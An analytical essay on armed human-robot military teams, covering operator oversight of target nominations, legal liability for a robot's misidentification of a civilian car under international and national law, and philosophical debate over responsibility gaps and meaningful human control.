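Training can help operators catch more of the machine's errors by teaching them where it fails. Puscas argues that operators need an accurate mental model of the system, including how much it does by itself, how its behaviour changes between environments and where it is most vulnerable. An operator who knows that the software often mistakes farm machinery for armour in low light will check a target nominated at dusk more carefully. Without this knowledge, she has to trust or suspect every image equally.

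Old habits are a problem because people tend to use a new interface like their previous one. Software that keeps learning is a bigger problem because it may learn one thing during training and another in the field, making the operator's knowledge outdated without her noticing. Armies therefore have to decide how often to repeat the training as well as how long it should last. An update that changes the software's typical mistakes seems a good reason to repeat it immediately.

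Puscas doesn't measure how much any of this raises the catch rate. In the illustrative case, training that raised it from 30% to 80% would reduce wrong engagements from 7 to 2, but a particular course may not achieve this. Some people stay alert better than others, and even well-chosen and well-trained people make more mistakes during long periods of supervision.

An army could test how well its own operators judge a robot's target nominations by mixing false nominations with correct ones in exercises and recording how many of each the operators reject. The exercises would have to include fatigue, radio traffic and realistic time limits. Operators should not know how many false nominations to expect, because someone who expects half to be false will check much more carefully than someone who expects one in a hundred.

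### When approval protects

Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of human control from earlier NATO work, each a matter of degree. They concern whether people can choose freely among the available actions, change the system's behaviour, take enough time to decide, understand the situation, understand the system, and predict what it and its surroundings will do. Human control is only nominal if people are present mainly to satisfy a policy and have little influence.

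The Patriot crews had the choice and the means to veto, but their control was weak because they lacked time, accurate information and enough knowledge of the system. The RACER operator could also choose, and the robots waited for her decision. It is unclear whether she had enough time and understood enough, because the published accounts describe the cropped images and the approval rule but not how well operators judged the images.

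Requiring a person's approval does not by itself make an armed robot safe. If the system works as designed, the requirement protects people when the operator is absent or the link is down, because the robot does not fire without an answer. When the operator does answer, the protection depends on her catching errors, so there is none if she approves every request.

A record that the operator pressed "approve" doesn't show that she had a fair chance to notice a mistake. A commander who knows from exercises that his operators catch only 30% of errors has to plan for the other 70%. He could reduce the number of targets the system nominates, give the operators more time, send a drone for a closer look before each attack, or keep the weapon away from places where civilians are likely to be.

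## Who is liable in law when a teamed robot causes unlawful harm

When a robot shoots and kills the wrong person, the mission log may record who approved the shot. A court would also have to establish what that person knew, what duties she had and which body of law applied to her. Depending on the answers, a state may be liable for the death even though nobody goes to prison, or the victim's family may have no claim against anyone.

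The robot itself is never liable. A few scholars would change this, including Gabriel Hallevy, who counts any movement of a machine as an "act" in the criminal sense, even when a person is steering it. The international lawyer Gaeta (2024) replies in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that criminal law is about human will and action. In her view, the person who uses an autonomous weapon carries out the attack, even when software finds and selects the target. UN work on such weapons has reaffirmed that a state also remains responsible for the AI it uses in armed conflict, according to the journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026).

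### Duties before and during an attack

Most of the relevant duties come from Additional Protocol I (1977), which added rules on the conduct of war to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but customary law binds states even without a treaty. In round-table proceedings published by IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, a speaker from the Israeli armed forces accepted that customary law requires certain precautions in attack, but said that states disagree about the exact scope of those precautions.

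The rule of distinction, in Articles 48 and 51, allows soldiers to attack only military targets. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes this law, explains in its casebook that the only people soldiers may target are combatants, other fighters and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. If it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one.

Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The comparison depends on what the attacker could expect, so an unforeseeable death does not make an attack disproportionate.

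Article 57 requires precautions, and in a human-machine team different people must take them. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from a disproportionate attack. A lieutenant who sends an armed robot to a road junction is planning an attack, and an operator who approves a target is deciding on one. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre, stresses that lawyers must work out exactly what the article requires of those who plan, decide on and execute an attack.

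The ICRC separately lists the duty to cancel an attack as soon as it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does not name who must do this, but in a human-machine team it will usually be the operator. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that the duty binds only people who have the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. An operator who is busy with other robots may have the authority to stop an attack but be unable to do so in practice.

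Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but doesn't require a human to do it, so software might one day do the checking. Even then, the duty would stay with the person who relied on the software. A lieutenant who relies on a program he knows can't distinguish a tractor from a tank has not verified his target.

### A robot fires on a civilian car

Suppose that two states are at war and an infantry platoon is guarding a road into a town using a tracked robot armed with a machine gun. The lieutenant allows the robot to fire at armed vehicles on one stretch of the road. An operator switches the gun on and can veto each shot. A family drives up with steel pipes on the roof of their car. The software misidentifies the car as a pickup truck with a mounted gun, the operator sees nothing wrong in the image, and the robot fires and kills two people.

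In the basic version of this case, the robot had passed its tests for this kind of road, the lieutenant had set sensible limits and the operator was paying attention. Lawyers disagree on whether anyone has broken the law. Some hold that the rules on targeting implicitly permit honest and reasonable mistakes, which would make the attack lawful. Gaeta thinks such a mistake does not affect whether a state has violated the ban on attacking civilians. This matters to the family because states owe reparations only for unlawful acts.

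### What the operator intended and knew

A crime usually consists of a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. The act is easy to establish here because the operator launched the attack by switching on the gun. On Gaeta's analysis, the software's error does not change this, just as a shell going astray would not.

Her state of mind is harder to prove. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends an act if she means to do it, and intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the circumstance is that the people under attack are civilians, and Gaeta reads the court's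 rules as requiring the attacker to know this. The operator thought she was looking at a gun truck, so she is not guilty of this crime.

The dispute is about recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia made convictions easier in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, by accepting that it was enough if the attacker should have been aware that the victim was a civilian. A Bosnian court later took the same approach. The lawyer Marta Bo, whom Gaeta cites, thinks the International Criminal Court can punish most indiscriminate attacks if "intentionally" attacking civilians includes the most serious risk-taking, but that most will otherwise go unpunished.

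In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) accepts that recklessness is enough for some war crimes, but argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably cause serious violations that even this broader standard does not cover, because nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. In her view, nobody can or should be criminally liable for those violations.

National military law covers some less serious failures. The American military code, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, which a prosecutor could prove without showing what the operator knew about the people in the car.

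Civilian courts have also convicted a driver who was supposed to be watching a partly automated car. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. Tesla sold Autopilot as an aid to drivers, so the driver was still required to be vigilant, and Gaeta thinks this is why the automation made no difference to the driver's conviction. But the driver had only one car to watch and could see the road, while a robot's operator may have to watch several machines and may not be able to see their surroundings.

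A crime can be just as hard to establish when people make every decision. In August 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after its planners mistook the driver for a bomber. The US Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

### Whether a robot can be a subordinate

Command responsibility under Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that forces under a commander's effective command and control committed crimes as a result of his failure to control them properly. A prosecutor must also show that he knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, stop or report them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than the knowledge that Article 30 requires, so applying Article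 28 to robots is tempting.

This view has some merit, because a commander controls a robot in some of the ways he controls a soldier. He decides where it goes, limits its fire and can withdraw it if it performs badly. A bad test report should make him expect trouble, as a soldier's record of violence would.

But Article 28 applies only when someone else commits a crime, and a robot can't commit one because it has no intent. Nor can a commander report a robot for prosecution. It makes more sense to treat the operator as the commander's subordinate and the robot as the operator's weapon. If the operator uses the robot to commit a crime that the commander should have foreseen, the commander may be liable. In the basic version of the car case, the operator commits no crime, so Article 28 does not apply. The lieutenant could still be liable for his own acts, for example if he had ordered the robot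 to fire at every car.

A commander may also know his robots' error rate, which complicates the question of whether he knew they would hit civilians. Suppose that one in a hundred of their attacks does. Before any single attack, he has good reason to expect that it won't. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 attacks will hit civilians is more than 99%.

A prosecutor could argue that he was therefore aware that his robots would kill civilians in the ordinary course of events. Article 30 does not settle whether such statistical knowledge is enough. It probably shouldn't be enough by itself, because artillery commanders also know that some of their shells will kill civilians over a long war. Prosecutors also normally charge people with particular attacks.

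### The state that sent the robot

It is easier to hold a state responsible than an individual, because nobody has to prove what a soldier was thinking unless the broken rule itself requires it. Under Article 4 of the general rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own. The armed forces are such an organ, so an attack that a platoon carries out with a robot counts as an attack by the state.

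Bérénice Boutin requires a causal link between a person's conduct and the violation, and has argued that full autonomy weakens this link. An operator who steers the weapon provides the link. If the operator can only override the weapon, Boutin finds the link in the officials and commanders who authorised it and set its parameters. If nobody can intervene after launch, she considers the link too weak and would instead treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control.

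Gaeta replies that Boutin has misunderstood what an act of the state is, because the soldiers who use the weapon already act for the state. In the car case the operator could veto each shot, so both scholars would reach the same result. Gaeta's view seems better for other cases, because a state shouldn't be able to weaken its responsibility by removing its operators.

Article 91 of the Protocol requires a state that violates the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands". It also makes the state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, including acts against orders. The state therefore couldn't avoid responsibility by showing that the operator had ignored the lieutenant's limits. It might plead *force majeure*, meaning an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control, but Gaeta thinks a malfunction would not easily meet the plea's strict conditions.

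None of this gives the family a direct claim. Under these rules, states normally bring claims against other states, and international law gives civilians no individual remedy for their losses in war, as Crootof (2022) points out in *War Torts*.

The duty to review a weapon arises long before any attack. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of the platoon's robot would need to know how often it misidentifies civilian vehicles, and in what light and terrain. They could approve it only for some places. William Boothby, a former British military lawyer whom Gaeta cites, argues that a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers is not indiscriminate by nature if the state intends to use it only where and when there are no civilians.

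The Protocol sets up no body to check these reviews. It also doesn't specify whether a software update makes an approved robot a new weapon. An update that changes how the robot recognises targets seems a good reason to review the robot again, since earlier test results may no longer apply.

### The company that built it

Engineers are hard to prosecute for war crimes. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and Gaeta observes that programmers usually work in peacetime, without any particular war in mind. Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers partly decide how a weapon complies with the law and keep significant control over it when soldiers use it, so they could be liable if they foresaw the risk of a crime. Gaeta's argument is also weaker for an engineer who sends software updates to the front during a war.

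Civil claims are more promising because they don't require the same state of mind, as the legal blog Rethinking SLIC notes. In a product liability claim, the family would have to show that the robot was defective and the defect caused the deaths. The defect might be in the design, one badly made sensor or the warnings to users. In a negligence claim, they would have to show that the company took too little care. For either claim, they would need the robot's logs and test results, which the army and the company hold.

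American manufacturers have an extra protection, the government contractor defence. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash. His father claimed that a badly designed escape hatch had trapped him. The court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

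- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court wanted to keep juries from second-guessing the government's choices about military design. If the US Army had specified that the robot must fire unless the operator vetoed the shot within five seconds, the family could not sue the company over that choice. The misidentified car is less clear, because the Army may have required a certain accuracy without specifying how the software should recognise a car. A court would have to decide whether an accuracy target is a "reasonably precise" specification of behaviour that the software learned from data.

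The family could lose even if this defence failed. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system on the *Vincennes*. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims, reasoning that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the armed forces direct force against. The United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million in 1996 under a settlement with Iran, not a court order.

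### Four changes to the car case

Each variation in the table changes one fact in the basic case. The results are the most likely ones, and several are open to dispute.

| What changes | Operator | Commander | State | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator ignored a warning | War crime if she knew the passengers were civilians; disputed if she knew only of a risk | Liable if he should have foreseen her crime or failed to report it | Responsible | Probably not liable |
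| The operator had too many robots | Probably no war crime | Possible charge under national law | Responsible if better supervision was feasible | Liable only if it overstated how many robots one person could supervise |
| The commander used the robot outside its tested conditions | Not liable unless she knew | Possible war crime, depending on what he knew | Responsible | Probably not liable if it stated the limits |
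| The maker knew of the fault | Not liable | Not liable | Responsible on Gaeta's view of mistakes | Liable in principle, but US courts may reject the claim |

Suppose a soldier by the road radios that there are children in the car, and the operator hears him but lets the robot fire. If she believed him, she knew she was attacking civilians. If she thought he might be right and didn't check, she would probably be convicted under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, but might not be under the International Criminal Court's. If automation bias led her to trust the software over the soldier, she honestly believed the car was a military target, which would be a defence under Article 30. She could still be charged with dereliction of duty.

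The veto arrangement also makes the operator harder to convict. She switched on the gun before she knew about the car and took no action after the warning, so her lawyer could argue that she never knowingly attacked anyone. The prosecutor could reply that "directing" an attack covers every step of the decision, as Gaeta reads the word, and that she was still directing this attack when the warning arrived. If the robot had needed her approval, she would have had to press a button after hearing the warning, and her lawyer could not make this argument.

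In the second variation, the operator is supervising five robots, doesn't see a passenger waving a white cloth, and doesn't know that the passengers are civilians. On Britain's reading of Article 57, she may not have had a duty to stop the attack, because she had no practical possibility of doing so. The lieutenant's legal position is worse if the unit's trials had supported only two robots per operator, because he had a duty to choose methods that limit harm to civilians. But overloading an operator doesn't mean he knew that civilians would die, so he is more likely to face a court martial for negligence than a trial in The Hague.

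In the third variation, the testers approved the robot for open country in daylight, but the lieutenant used it at dusk on the edge of a town, where it misidentified any long object on a roof as a gun. Article 51 prohibits attacks by a method that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target, and this seems to be such a method. Yet Gaeta concludes that the International Criminal Court could probably not prosecute such an attack as a crime in itself. Its prosecutor would have to show that the lieutenant knew either that he was attacking civilians or that the attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The court's list of war crimes includes the second offence only for wars between states. So the lieutenant might break the law of war without committing a crime that the court could try. If nobody had told him about the test limits, investigators would have to find out who kept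 them from him.

In the fourth variation, the company's own tests had revealed the fault with roof loads, but it kept quiet to protect a contract. It can't rely on the government contractor defence, because it failed to warn the government of a danger only the company knew about. The reasoning in *Koohi* could still defeat the family's claim. The US government could sue under the False Claims Act if the company had knowingly deceived it to get paid, but the damages would go to the government and any whistleblower. Gaeta cites Scharre's point that a software flaw in one robot is likely to exist in every identical robot, so other platoons would be in danger too.

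### Britain's law on self-driving cars

Brigadier General Henrik Sommer, who wrote the preface to the NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, thought armed forces should take note of the legal problems of driverless cars. Britain has since passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which divides liability between the person in the car and the company behind the system.

While an authorised car drives itself, the person in a position to take control is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, each car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If the car breaks traffic law, the government can fine the entity or suspend the authorisation.

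Suppose the car reaches roadworks it can't handle and issues a "transition demand", which requires the person to take control within a set time. The person must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to prepare, and the car must drive safely in the meantime. The immunity ends when the time runs out. But the car must cope safely if the person doesn't respond. If it doesn't, and that failure causes the offence, the person remains immune.

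The person still commits an offence by using a car in an obviously dangerous state, for example with a badly damaged sensor. Compensation comes under a separate law already in force, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026). The insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The heaviest penalties in the 2024 Act are for companies that hide dangers. A company commits an offence if it gives the government misleading safety information or fails to provide required information. If accurate and complete information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of accident, and an accident of that kind kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum penalty is 14 years in prison. A senior manager who consented to the original offence is also guilty of it.

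Nobody can use the immunity yet, because ministers can't authorise any self-driving vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in force. They plan to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect earlier, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's notice on Part 5. The Act should be fully in operation in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

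The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* could apply to some military driving. Its rules on users-in-charge cover people and vehicles in the service of the Crown, so a soldier sitting in a self-driving army lorry on a British road could have the same immunity as a civilian. A ground robot's operator could not have this immunity, because a user-in-charge must be inside the vehicle. Supervised autonomy does not count as self-driving under the Act, because someone is monitoring the vehicle with a view to immediate intervention.

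The nearest equivalent to the robot's operator is a licensed company that oversees journeys with nobody in charge on board. The company has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. An army could likewise make the unit, rather than the individual soldier, responsible for having enough people to watch its robots.

The rest of the scheme for self-driving cars is hard to apply to combat. Ministers can specify the roads and conditions in which a car may drive itself and hold it to the standard of a careful and competent driver. An enemy deliberately creates conditions that the tests did not cover, and the army decides where to send the robot, so it would be unfair to make the company answer for every shot. There is usually no insurer to pay the victims first. Parliament also could not protect a soldier from prosecution by the International Criminal Court.

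Armies could still copy the transition demand, so that an operator would not be liable for a robot's actions until it had given her a warning she could notice and enough time to respond. This would probably have protected the Patriot crews, who had ten seconds and misleading displays. The offence of hiding safety information would also suit the company that concealed the roof-load fault much better than the law of war crimes does.

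### Proposals to cover the remaining harm

Some proposals would make more individuals answerable. Gaeta suggests that the Article 36 duty to review new weapons might fall on the people involved in developing or acquiring them as well as on the state. Someone who seriously neglected the review could then be criminally liable, though she accepts that lawyers have not yet explored the idea properly.

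In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would work with a system in simulations, exercises and trials, then authorise what it may do when events are too fast or too slow for people to follow. In the car case, a directive could be good evidence of what the lieutenant knew about the robot's limits. It could also be his best defence if the directive was sensible and the robot failed anyway. Devitt offers a method for writing directives but leaves the legal requirements for each weapon to others.

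Neither of the proposals above would help the family in the basic version of the case, in which nobody was careless. In 2016, Crootof proposed a law of "war torts", a tort being a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. States would be accountable for serious violations that their autonomous weapons cause, even if nobody acted wilfully. Her 2022 proposal would extend this by making states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war, whatever the weapon. Crootof argues that this would make victims more likely to receive compensation and give states a reason to reduce the harm. Under this proposal, the family would have to prove that the state's forces killed their relatives, but not that the attack was unlawful.

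The main objection to war torts is that states are unlikely to accept open-ended liability for attacks they consider lawful. The United States and Britain made voluntary payments to civilians in Afghanistan, which suggests they see some reason to pay, but such payments give victims no right to compensation. A state might also object that a duty to pay makes a lawful attack look like a crime. Crootof replies that war torts and war crimes would serve different purposes, as tort law and criminal law do within a country.

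A rich army could come to treat compensation as the price of using weapons carelessly, especially if the payments are low. Prosecutors would therefore still have to pursue reckless commanders.

It would also be difficult to prove that the robot fired the shots that caused the harm in a town where both sides are firing, especially since the state that owns the robot holds its logs. If the state refuses to hand over the logs, a tribunal could presume that the robot fired those shots.

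## Whether teaming closes the gap in moral responsibility

Compensation could help the family whose car the robot fired on, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone deserves blame for the two deaths. Nobody was careless in the basic version of that case, and some philosophers think such deaths fall into a responsibility gap. Human-machine teaming is one proposed answer. *Human-Machine Teaming and Its Legal and Ethical Implications* (Chen and Wingfield, 2020) recommends it, along with accountability and checks and balances, as a way to build law and ethics into AI systems.

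### The argument for a gap

The classic version of the argument dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, compared learning machines with ordinary objects such as candles. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode and the user had no control over the explosion. In Matthias's view, an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying what the device will do.

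A machine that learns during use no longer fits this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, estimates how difficult each stretch was, and uses this experience to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. The argument has three steps:

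1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he or she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they work, so in some cases nobody can predict or control what they do.
3. In those cases, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to a robot that commits what we would normally call a war crime. He considers several people who might be responsible, including the designers and the commanding officer, and finds none of them satisfactory. He also holds that fighting justly requires that we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths that occur. Since he thinks this is impossible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

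Matthias's second step is strongest for robots that keep learning in the field. He points out that a system has to make errors to learn by trial and error, and that people can test how a neural network behaves but can't read what it has learned. But if a robot's software stays fixed between updates, engineers can at least test the exact version that soldiers will use. An army can therefore narrow the gap by turning off learning in its armed robots during missions.

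The first step depends on how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. Nobody could foresee that the robot would mistake this particular car for a gun truck, but its testers could foresee that it would sometimes mistake a loaded car for one. We blame a driver who speeds past a school even though he doesn't know which child might run out. General knowledge of a danger can be enough for blame if taking the risk was unreasonable. Cases are harder when the risk was reasonable and someone died anyway.

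### What a person in the team restores

An operator who has to approve each shot has control, and we can ask her to explain her decision to fire on a particular car. It is less certain that she knows enough about the target. If steel pipes on the car's roof look like a gun in the only image she has, she made the decision to fire but has a good excuse.

Matthias anticipates this remedy in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He argues that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every diagnosis. This objection is weaker for armed robots, because a robot that searches a hillside and draws enemy fire is useful even if a person decides on every shot. The objection is much stronger when an army wants the robot because jamming or speed rules out human approval.

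An operator who only supervises has control if she notices a mistake in time to stop it. If she was watching another robot, as ordered, she neither knew about the shot nor had a real chance to prevent it. She is responsible for watching as well as her orders and equipment allow. As with the man in Gardner's example who could have shouted, it makes sense to ask why she did nothing only if she saw what was about to happen.

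A lieutenant who sets the target type, area and time, and then loses contact, has no control over the individual shot. But he decided to send the robot, and he could have found out how often it makes mistakes. Devitt observes that people can feel responsible for things that happen long after they act, as a gardener does for a harvest six months after planting. But people can feel responsible without deserving blame, and a gardener doesn't deserve blame for a hailstorm. If the lieutenant took a reasonable risk, he can justify his decision, and perhaps nobody is to blame for deaths caused by the robot's mistakes.

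An army that wants someone to be responsible for the shot itself, and not just for the risk, needs a person who approves each shot and has enough information to judge when to refuse.

### The moral crumple zone

Adding a person can also create the opposite problem, in which that person is blamed for an accident because he or she was closest to it, despite having had little control over the system. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

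Devitt relates this idea to how people discuss misconduct by soldiers. "Bad apples" know how they should behave and choose not to, while "mad apples" have lost the ability to judge. She suggests adding the "cooked apple", a sane soldier whose role in a complex system has shrunk so much that he lacks independence, an understanding of the situation and the ability to act. Devitt thinks such soldiers are not responsible for their decisions.

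Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal describe a civilian case that shows how easily this could happen. Boeing moved the engines on its 737 MAX 8 airliner and added an automated system to compensate. According to preliminary findings, on two flights the system wrongly detected that the nose was too high and put the aircraft into a dive. Both aircraft had just taken off, so the pilots had no time to take over, and the manual did not include enough information about the changes. Boeing had also presented the aircraft as closely related to earlier 737s, which suggested that pilots needed little retraining.

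Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal ask about the responsibility of the airlines, the training organisations, Boeing's engineers and software developers, and the regulators in several countries, as well as that of the pilots. An investigator who looked only at the cockpit would find only that the pilots failed to override a machine. The pilots had the authority to take control, but others had decided how much they knew about the system.

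The Tesla driver convicted after the crash near Los Angeles seems a much weaker example of a moral crumple zone, because the driver's only task was to watch the road. Both vehicles were partly automated, so we can't judge from automation alone whether blaming the nearest person is fair. That depends on whether the person had the information and time to do better.

Unfair blame can also make operators less willing to act. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal warn that an operator who could be punished for a well-meant intervention that goes wrong may prefer to do nothing and blame the machine. An army could reduce this incentive by judging operators on what they could see at the time and protecting them when a reasonable intervention turns out badly.

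### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is supposed to prevent both problems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for it: the system must respond to human reasons (tracking), and its acts must be traceable to a person who understood the system (tracing).

In the car case, the lieutenant wanted to stop armed vehicles and spare families. A robot that fires at steel pipes does not respond to those reasons, so tracking fails even though an operator is watching. A defensive turret that reliably fires only at incoming rockets might meet both conditions with nobody watching, if the officer who switched it on understood it. Testing for these conditions is therefore better than only asking whether a human is in the loop.

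Tracking is hard to apply when people in a team have different reasons. The commander may want the road closed no matter what, while the operator wants to avoid shooting civilians. Someone has to decide whose reasons the robot should respond to. Tracking also comes in degrees, and we can't tell from the two conditions whether a robot that correctly distinguishes 99 cars out of 100 is good enough.

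The difficulty with tracing is how much a person must understand. The F-35 fighter runs on about 24 million lines of code, and Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal consider it unrealistic to expect operators to understand such systems in detail. They suggest a standard closer to that of drivers, who may not understand the engine but do understand the warning lights. This seems fair for operators, but warning lights help only with faults the designers anticipated, and the people who approve the robot for use need to know more.

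If either condition fails, control was inadequate, but we still don't know whom to blame. We also have to ask who sent the robot out in that state, and whether they could have known about the problem.

### Advance control directives

Devitt's advance control directives are meant to give commanders this understanding before a mission. Her method has roughly five steps:

1. Staff collect information about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather, and build a simulation of the battlefield.
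2. The commander works through the mission in the simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow down events that are too fast for people to follow and speed up long periods in which little happens.
3. They decide what the robot may do, under what conditions and in what order. They also check that it interprets its orders correctly, and they adjust its limits.
4. The commander signs the directive, which requires detailed knowledge of the robot. Devitt suggests that a higher commander should also understand it and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.
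5. During the mission, the robot compares its surroundings with the scenarios in the directive and acts only within the authorised limits. It records what it does and sends the commander the record when the link returns.

The directive would also specify which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which behaviour the commander has authorised. In the car case, a simulation that included civilian cars with loads on their roofs might have revealed the fault. A lieutenant who saw the fault in the simulation and signed anyway would clearly deserve blame.

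Devitt accepts that the medical directives she uses as a model for her proposal have a poor record. Many studies have found no link between them and the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and it is hard to discuss every possibility in enough depth. She replies that an army can restrict a machine to a few functions and that the machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind. But those restrictions don't control who the robot encounters on the road. Her reply is more convincing for robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, one of her less controversial examples, than for an armed robot near a town.

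A commander's signature also does little to establish moral responsibility if the commander lacked the relevant facts. Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information because someone else had an agenda would not be morally responsible. The blame would then seem to belong to whoever withheld the rest.

### Accepting responsibility beforehand

A simpler remedy is for a commander to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. Devitt lists the courage to do this among the qualities that commanders of autonomous systems need. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal recommend that the Dutch army settle command responsibility before every deployment. Investigators would then know whom to question, and a commander who expected to be questioned would have a strong reason to read the test reports.

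But promising to take responsibility doesn't make someone blameworthy for things he could neither foresee nor control. An officer who promises to answer for the weather may have a duty to explain the army's response to a flood, but he doesn't deserve blame for the rain. Sparrow's premise requires that we can *justly* hold someone responsible, and it isn't just to blame someone only because he volunteered.

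Accepting responsibility in advance could even create a moral crumple zone if a junior officer signs because his superiors expect him to. The commander needs the power to refuse to use the robot, and enough time and information to decide whether to use it. With these, he can fairly accept responsibility for the risk he takes, though not for every possible result.

### Control over the robot's whole life

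Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal criticise the habit of looking only at the operator's control, because many people influence what a robot does. They propose control at five stages of its life:

- **Design:** future operators help to decide what the robot is for and how they will control it.
- **Manufacture:** the army oversees its contractors and reviews the factory settings.
- **Testing:** the people who will use the robot learn to predict how it will respond.
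- **Operation:** the army monitors every change, including routine maintenance and software updates.
- **Decommissioning:** the army considers who might buy or reuse the robot or its parts.

This fits the car case better than any remedy that concerns only the operator or the lieutenant, because the people who trained and tested the software had more influence over how it classified the car than the soldiers at the roadside did.

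Australia has described a similar system to other governments, with legal checks from design to use. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal find it useful but think it is too early to conclude that it would solve the responsibility problem. They question how far states can control private manufacturers and ask what would have to change once robots learn more by themselves.

When many people share control, it can also happen that none of them deserves much blame. Suppose a designer accepts a slightly poor camera, a tester skips the trials at dusk, an official shortens the training course and a lieutenant skims the list of the system's limits. Each lapse is minor, but together they lead to two deaths. The "shared accountability" that Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal recommend could make this worse if everyone is a little responsible and nobody has to decide.

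An army could instead name one person at each stage who must examine the accumulated risks and can stop the robot from moving to the next stage. The four faults would still be small and separate, but these people would have a duty to notice that the faults were adding up, and we could fairly blame anyone who didn't look.

### Whether robots create a special gap

Other writers deny that autonomous weapons create any new problem. Schieman argues that such a weapon can cause harm but can't deserve praise or blame, so it serves the military as a tool. On this view, our existing moral understanding of war is enough to decide who is to blame for a wrongful killing. Armies already share responsibility among the people who make, supply, order and fire weapons.

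In The Strategy Bridge's *Strategy, Ethics, and Trust Issues*, Ryan quotes Johnson's reply that whether a responsibility gap arises "depends on human choices not technological complexity". If an army deploys a robot nobody understands, we can blame the people who chose to deploy it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

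Müller goes further in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* and claims that autonomous weapons make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. This is plausible if the robot records what its sensors detected and who set its limits, since a rifle keeps no such record. But the record helps only if the army releases it, and it may not explain why the software classified a car as a gun truck.

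Even Matthias accepts that harm without blame is not new. In another of his examples, a technician remotely steers a rover on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible for the loss, which society bears.

Sparrow's premise about responsibility in just war is either too strict or too weak to rule out robots. If every death requires someone who deserves blame, ordinary artillery accidents would make almost any war unjust. If someone only has to be responsible for deciding to use the weapon, the commander who sends a robot can meet the requirement. Sparrow's argument needs a robot independent enough that its commander isn't responsible for what it does, but not independent enough to be responsible itself. Today's ground robots seem closer to Schieman's tools, because they can't give reasons for what they do.

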